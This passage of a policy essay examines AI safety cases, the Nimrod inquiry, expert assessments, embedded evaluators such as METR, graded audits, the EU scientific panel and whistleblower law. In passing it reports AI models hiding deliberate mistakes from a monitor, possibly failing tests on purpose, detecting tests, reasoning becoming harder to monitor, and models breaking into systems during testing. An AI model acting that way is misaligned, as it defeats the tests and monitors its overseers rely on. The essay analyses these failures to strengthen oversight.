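The developer in the 50-task example could write a short safety case for its newer model, which solved 19 tasks when the threshold was 25. Suppose it claims that, until 30 June, a person with no hacking skills can't use the model to break into a well-defended company network, even with the safeguards off. The case might have four steps, with evidence that is also invented:

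| Step | Evidence | Argument | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tasks cover the skills a break-in needs | Professional hackers matched the tasks to 30 past break-ins | Someone who lacks these skills gets stuck | Attackers won't find a new kind of route |
| 2. The score is close to the model's full ability | Two more weeks of work on prompts and tools raised it from 17 to 19 | If much ability were hidden, the extra work should have revealed more | The model didn't fail on purpose |
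| 3. A model with this score can't guide a novice through a whole break-in | Novices failed on a simulated network with older models that scored 25 to 30 | A weaker model should help them less | Real networks are at least as hard to enter |
| 4. The model on sale is no more capable than the one tested | Both have the same weights, and customers can't retrain them | The same model has the same abilities | Nobody builds much better tools for it before 30 June |

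An official can learn from the table which version of the model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried, what they compared it with and when the conclusion expires, none of which is in the label "below threshold".

The official can also connect the case to later evidence, such as the experiment in which GPT-6 Astra hid deliberate mistakes from a monitor. If the newer model might do the same, the assumption in step 2 is in doubt, and somebody should review the case. An official who had only the label would have no reason to connect the two.

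The argument column is the easiest to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that has test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Without an argument, readers have to guess how those tests are meant to support such a broad claim.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose an argument has four steps, all of them necessary, and experts are 90% sure of each, with independent doubts. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten such steps, it would be about 35%. To be 90% sure of the four-step argument, the experts would need to be about 97.4% sure of each step.

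Doubts about different steps are rarely independent, so the chance that the whole argument holds could be anywhere from 60%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together.

The 66% is the probability that the argument holds, but the claim could be true even if the argument fails. For example, novices might give up for reasons unrelated to the model. If the claim were true in half the cases where the argument failed, its overall probability would be about 83%.

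A second line of argument can help more than further work on the first. If the developer also argued that its safeguards block hacking requests, and that argument had an independent 66% chance of holding, the chance that at least one of the two held would be about 88%. But a model that can tell when it is being tested might undermine both arguments.

Nobody can measure these percentages precisely, and developers can manipulate them. One that merged the four steps into a single step and claimed 90% confidence in it would seem to gain 24 percentage points without learning anything. The calculation is still a useful check on an author who is "confident" about every step and equally confident about the conclusion.

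### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the ministry had outsourced all of it to the manufacturer. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base took no part, and few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it did not properly address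 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Thirty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a fault with a 3% chance of causing a disaster each year would cause none in 30 years about 40% of the time. The Nimrod's risk was also probably growing as the aircraft aged.

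In 2017 the safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander named this kind of failure "probative blindness". It happens when safety work makes people more confident without giving them much evidence about whether the system is safe. One way to detect it is to ask whether the work would have turned out differently if the system had been dangerous. Suppose an official is 80% sure that an aircraft is safe, and the team writing its safety case then approves it. If the team would approve any aircraft, the official should still be 80% sure. If the team would approve every safe aircraft but only half of the dangerous ones, the official should now be 89% sure. The Nimrod's team seems to have been close to approving any aircraft.

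The inquiry found that military safety cases in general were long documents, written by consultants, that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Authors set out to show that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be, and auditors checked whether they had followed the process. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors of railway safety cases tended to "chase paper trails".

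Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, a major role for front-line staff and a new name, "Risk Cases", to discourage authors from assuming safety. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports, however, that offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

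People could easily misread Haddon-Cave's recommendation that safety cases be "home-grown" when they apply it to AI. He meant that the armed forces or their regulator should write them instead of the manufacturer. An AI developer is the manufacturer, so if it cited the recommendation as a reason to write its own safety case, it would be doing the opposite of what he advised.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". The public record is biased against them because inquiries follow accidents and don't examine the safety cases that worked. Their benefit is also hard to demonstrate. Britain made offshore operators write safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents wouldn't show which reform had worked. Support for the format therefore rests mainly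 on argument and professional experience.

### What AI developers borrowed and left out

Interest in safety cases for the most advanced AI models grew quickly after two 2024 papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Both groups justified the idea partly by its use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, reply that this justification works only if AI researchers borrow the methods as well as the name. Otherwise, experience with reactors and aircraft gives little reason to trust an AI safety case.

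Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI literature mostly leaves out evidence from before and after a system's release. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They keep a log of hazards, assign someone to deal with each one, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers usually concentrate on the decision to release a model, and argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with arguing that an aircraft is safe because it didn't crash in a test, without asking how engineers designed it.

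The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models support this criticism because they happened during tests, which a safety case limited to release would not have covered. A hazard log for the development period could have listed the test environment's route to the internet.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behaviour from its design, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. An application may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice, so the application's owner can't freeze the version described in the safety case. Records of careful development would show that a developer had taken precautions, but most of the evidence for safety would still have to come from testing.

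Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates and software that updates a safety case after each round of design or testing. These tools could keep a case current at a reasonable cost, which matters when developers release new models every few months. They could also reproduce a fault that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases, some of which were so formulaic that secretaries at consulting firms prepared them.

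Feakins and colleagues also repeat some of the old problems. The top claim in their worked example is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of two earlier York researchers, who said a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe.

They also object to a recommendation by Clymer and colleagues to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. The point about the history is fair, but it isn't a strong objection to the recommendation, since a reviewer might still benefit from reading both documents even if the ministry was right not to replace one with the other.

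### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has adopted something similar to that second document. In September 2026 it published guidelines on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run on a frontier model continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, announced that the company had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release.

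Bu's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the September guidelines in more detail. After a team writes a safety case, a colleague writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run at once.

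These rules address several failures of the Nimrod safety case by assigning someone to argue that the system is dangerous, naming the people responsible, and allowing the case to expire. Because the rules apply to training, they also cover hazards that arise before release.

The article makes the rules sound firmer than OpenAI did. It calls them requirements and safety red lines, whereas OpenAI called them "initial guidelines" and full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu later mentions that the company was still putting the recommendations into practice, but someone who read only the opening would probably think it had finished.

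A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a developer could weaken the system within its rules by choosing an agreeable colleague to write the dissent.

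It is too early for evidence that OpenAI's safety cases reduce risk. The company could provide some by publishing how many cases its reviewers rejected or sent back, and what changed as a result. If the reviewers had approved every case without changes, outsiders would have reason to suspect probative blindness, although the cases might also have been good.

### A public list of judgement calls

A safety case shows how a developer reached a conclusion, but its author decides which choices to explain. Martino Lena proposes giving part of that decision to the EU's AI Office. The Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, perhaps following the stages in the Code of Practice. It wouldn't tell developers what to choose at these points, but they would record each choice and the principle behind it.

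One entry might record how a developer scored refusals in tests of dangerous knowledge, with options such as "correct", "wrong" and "excluded". OpenAI and SecureBio would have chosen different options for GPT-6 Astra, and an official could have seen the difference without searching through the system card.

Another entry might cover what a developer does when a safeguard becomes less reliable. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. According to Martino Lena, the company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone would still have to decide how much deterioration to accept.

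A fixed list also makes omissions visible. If the list required developers to name anyone outside the company who had tested a model before release, a developer that had asked nobody would have to say so or leave the entry blank. A safety framework's changelog, even a complete one, wouldn't show this, because a developer can decide not to arrange a test without changing the framework.

The Office would have to decide which choices belong on the list. This could take more work than filling it in, because nearly every choice in a test involves judgement about which errors matter. A list of 20 entries would miss many of these choices, but few people would read a list of 500.

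Developers could answer with standard phrases or copy each other. Martino Lena hopes officials will learn from patterns, such as a company that repeatedly makes unusual choices, but that company might be the most careful one. If officials question only the unusual answers, the most common answer becomes the safest one to give, and a taxonomy meant to leave developers free to choose would push them towards the same choices.

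So far, only an argument supports this proposal. A simple test would be to have two groups of officials assess the same system card, give only one group a completed taxonomy, and count how many important choices each group notices.

### Expert assessments with stated confidence

A government that has to make policy for the whole industry needs a summary of evidence from many developers and researchers, such as the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contribute to it, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. A government can ask for changes or decline to support the report, but the writers have full discretion over the text.

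The IPCC gives governments more control over its climate reports. Their delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, while scientists check that the wording agrees with the full report. In 2014, delegates removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from one summary. The charts stayed in the full report, but people who read only the summary missed them. But governments find it harder to dismiss conclusions they have approved. The AI report is better protected from political editing, but the governments that read it have not approved its conclusions.

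The IPCC also has a system for stating confidence. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high, then combines the two into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is separate from likelihood. You might estimate a 50% chance of heads both for a coin you have tossed 10,000 times and for one you have never seen, but you would be much more confident in the first estimate.

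A single rating such as "low" doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. Anthropic reportedly kept that rating for automated research while becoming less confident in it. If risk and confidence were rated on separate scales, an official could see that the estimate had stayed the same while the evidence for it had weakened.

The International AI Safety Report has no comparable scale, so it describes uncertainty in prose. The February edition says that several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The phrase "could not rule out" is important because it makes clear that the tests did not show the models would help. The first edition says that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This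 records the disagreement, but not how many experts held each view or what evidence would change their minds.

One weakness of confidence ratings is that vague claims get high ones. "AI could contribute to serious harm" deserves very high confidence but helps nobody. "Models from mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help in a laboratory" is more useful, but it deserves low confidence because it rests mainly on one small trial. Writers who want to appear authoritative will be tempted to make vague claims.

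If the writers gave probabilities for specific claims, readers wouldn't have to interpret words like "unlikely" and could later check how accurate the probabilities were. Of 20 claims that a group rated 90% likely, about 18 should turn out to be true. If the group's claims were independent and each had only a 70% chance of being true, the chance of 18 or more being true would be about 4%, so even a short list would expose serious overconfidence. This check works only for claims that later prove true or false, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given date.

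A report on this scale takes a lot of expert time and soon goes out of date. The writers published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow. Even so, the February 2026 edition couldn't include that summer's break-ins or the Zero Energy results.

There is some evidence that the report influences rules, since the drafters of the EU's Code used its interim version to help decide which risks to list. That doesn't show that it improved their decisions. Influence also helps mistakes spread. According to Feakins and colleagues, the 2025 edition cited the recommendation to review risk cases alongside safety cases. If they are right about the history, an official who followed that advice could easily mistake risk cases for an established companion to safety cases.

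## Outside evaluators, scientific panels and protected reporting

The International AI Safety Report relies mostly on published evidence, so it can't restore a condition that a developer removed before publication. That takes someone who has seen the original, such as an evaluator invited by the developer, an official with a legal right of access, or an employee who decides to report a problem.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

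Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It said it can't publish all its safety information, because some would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, but it can let outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions with reasons.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in detail, in Japanese. Six METR employees get company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, which it considers easy to leak and rarely relevant to risk, though it can approve exceptions.

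Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the third.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve the text |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Evaluators publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove certain categories of information |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, including how it trains models and how its safeguards work | Same as tier 2 |

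Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category it may remove. METR can publish its opinion of any removal and state how much access it had. Anthropic had more control over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which it could have vetoed, and over METR's November study, from which it could redact anything non-public.

For its November work, METR kept the right to state whether redactions affected its findings. This right is useful even when a developer removes nothing, because if an evaluator always publishes such a statement, readers can treat "no important redactions" as evidence that the text is nearly complete. A developer's own risk report usually has no equivalent statement, so readers can't tell whether anything was left out.

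METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026 had weaker terms. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note. Any company could also have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR was candid about this, but a developer can still influence a report in this way without redacting anything.

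SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, has had less access to Anthropic than METR has had. 春夏冬 reports that, for a pilot review published in July, SecureBio received the unredacted text of Anthropic's February report on chemical and biological risks and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Unlike people in the retelling experiments, SecureBio could question the original author, although Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what SecureBio wrote.

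### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do that job.

Much of the argument about independence concerns personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's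 spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from leading developers are well suited to testing models. That is a good reason for METR to hire them, but it doesn't justify letting them review a former employer immediately.

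METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its reports on companies. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from the staff of the leading ones. It uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, but takes no payment for assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

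Gyges objects that the tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR through a RAND programme back to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Neither fact shows that anyone influenced a finding. METR could probably pay for many of its tokens, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But METR can get access to a developer's unreleased models and internal records only from the developer.

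Rules on conflicts of interest deal poorly with this kind of dependence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for evaluators called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't stop the hope of future access from affecting a current evaluation. The earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the funding and career ties between the forum's members and the AI industry.

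Transluce, another evaluator, is an example of disclosure under the standard. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. METR would have refused this money. Transluce's readers know about the funding, but they have no way of knowing how much to discount a favourable report on Claude because of it.

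Paying evaluators directly creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess, and it would prefer to have their work paid for by a pooled fund or government money. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep the relationship friendly, even if it is too large to depend on one client's fees.

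Gyges contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands and doubts that even a handful of METR's staff evaluate models. This is unfair, because METR's website lists 25 technical staff, but only six evaluators are inside Anthropic. Whether six are enough depends on how common a flaw they are looking for. If 1 in 20 safety decisions has the flaw, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If 1 in 10,000 has it, the evaluators would have to check about 30,000 decisions for the same chance. Even the sample of 60 works only if the evaluators choose it themselves.

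Small teams have found real problems. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks. These results support using a few skilled outsiders to look for weaknesses, but if those outsiders report nothing, that doesn't prove a company is safe.

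Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Bank supervisors work for governments that can punish a bank, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, similarly told Curi that voluntary transparency in general is good but depends only on the companies' goodwill.

Gyges also accuses Anthropic's chief executive of a "malicious lie", which these facts don't establish. They do show that METR is closer to a witness than a supervisor. METR has friends in the company but can still say inconvenient things, as it did when it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its threshold for automated research.

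Cotra, who works at METR, offers a partial answer to the problem of trust. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the evaluators too, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator. METR published an appendix on methods with its Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code. An evaluator's independence therefore matters most when readers can see little of its evidence and methods, as in the heavily redacted November study.

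### Graded audits

"METR reviewed the report" could mean that a few people read one document or that a team spent eleven weeks with internal data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor sees and takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and a baseline for advanced AI generally |
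| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of the company's risks, relying less on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its safety decisions, and interview staff. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment report looks like AAL-1, because it was based on a single internal document. The new arrangement with METR may come closer to AAL-2. Since AAL-4 isn't feasible, no auditor can yet promise that a developer hasn't deceived it, and a regulator should read even a very favourable audit with that in mind.

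People can repeat a level without the conditions it depends on, as they can with any other label. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. If METR had attached the condition "while the models remain this limited" to its conclusion that risk was low, that conclusion would have expired when a more capable model arrived.

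They also propose that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in the report and publish a redacted version, but their boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States.

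Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Transluce and other evaluators, which would gain from greater demand for audits. But the proposed rules would restrict these evaluators too, and would give Gyges much of the oversight that METR's contract lacks. The rules are still only a proposal, so there is no record of whether developers would accept the terms or the oversight body would use its powers.

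### The EU's scientific panel

In the EU, Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel that gives independent experts a route to an authority with the power to act. The Commission selects members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places, each with a renewable two-year term.

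Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The second ground could let the panel point out specialised models below the compute threshold, such as the biology model ESM3, that officials might otherwise miss.

An alert must describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel has no right to enter a developer's offices or search its files, but it can ask the Commission to request the information it needs from the developer.

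No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so this doesn't show that the panel has been idle or found nothing worrying. The panel's independence is also untested. Its members come from the same small field as METR's staff, and a declaration of interests may not mention friendships or hopes of a future job.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside developers. This would resemble bank supervision more closely than METR's arrangement does, since the teams could report directly to an office with the power to restrict a model. But staffing would be difficult, because teams of six at five developers would occupy 30 of the 40 safety staff the AI Office had before August. Martino Lena adds that access would not be enough, because officials would still judge developers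 largely by the developers' own definitions of safety.

For now, the AI Office can't rely on METR to tell it what happens inside Anthropic. METR has a contract to help the Office with the technical work of assessing the risk of losing control of AI. But the METR team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and Anthropic insists that the arrangement doesn't let other organisations obtain Anthropic's information. Officials who want the evidence behind METR's redacted study would have to demand it from Anthropic under Article 91.

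### Legal protection for staff

Officials can demand a document only if they suspect it exists, and an employee may be the only person who can tell them. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

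SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who sees that an important doubt has been removed from a public risk report may therefore be able to report a legal violation. A missing qualification would be harder to report than a false statement, because the employee would have to judge whether the omission was serious enough to mislead.

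Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The developer, which has most of the records, therefore carries the higher burden of proof.

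In the EU, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff, who may report directly to an authority. Going public is protected only in narrower circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or an authority's failure to act. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but might struggle to enforce European employment protections at home.

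Neither law treats a private evaluator such as METR as an authority. An employee who sends METR a document may have much less protection than if they had lawfully sent it to the attorney general, even if METR would understand it better. There is little public evidence of how well either system works. California's attorney general must begin publishing an annual summary of employees' reports in 2027, but the details will be anonymised and combined.

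### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is partly about what staff may tell an evaluator. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter a week later.

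*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not explain which information or policies it meant.

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. The letter describes Balesni's work with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

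Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send the evaluator something that company rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who annoy it. Knowing what happened would require the messages, the rules and the findings of the investigation, none of which are public.

A short version of the story already favored OpenAI's side of the dispute. Chan's article for the Associated Press begins by attributing the claim of a "breach of trust" to OpenAI. The description attached to the same story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) states that OpenAI fired the researchers "for a 'breach of trust'". The quotation marks suggest that somebody said this, but the description doesn't attribute it to the company or mention METR.

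The dismissals matter to anyone who relies on outside evaluators, because evaluators learn much of what they know from conversations with staff. If staff become unsure what they may say, they will probably say less. No redaction statement would reveal this, since METR can't report that a document is missing if nobody told it the document existed. OpenAI did not stop cooperating with METR. The results of the monitoring tests appeared two weeks after the letter, although the companies may have arranged those tests earlier. A written list of what staff may share with a named evaluator would protect both sides better than a general appeal to trust.

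### What each reader gets

The arrangements differ most in who can do something about a problem.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who can edit the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can remove certain categories of information | Anthropic, or an authority that reads METR's report |
| Graded audits (proposed) | The developer, on standard terms | The developer can correct errors and redact the public version | The developer's board and executives, and sometimes regulators |
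| EU scientific panel | The Commission, at the panel's request | The panel writes its own alerts | The AI Office |
| Protected reports by staff | Nobody, because staff already have it | The employee decides what to report | California's attorney general or the AI Office |

The public learns the most from embedded evaluators. They can describe how hard testers tried, whether safeguards were on and how uncertain the conclusion is, usually without revealing trade secrets. They are less able to share comparators and internal measurements that would help a competitor, which a reader may need to check the conclusion. Graded audits would add the conditions under which the conclusion expires and a clearer statement of what the auditor took on trust.

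A board or regulator that received a full audit could see every part of the claim, including the evidence for residual risk. The scientific panel's alerts should give the AI Office reasons as well as a conclusion, but the panel can include only what it has found out. The public may never see the audit or the alerts.

An employee's report is the best way to recover a fact that the developer knew and left out. But the report may be incomplete, because an employee who knows about a broken test may not know that another team repeated it successfully. A regulator can check by demanding the records of both tests, which it might not have known to ask for without the report.
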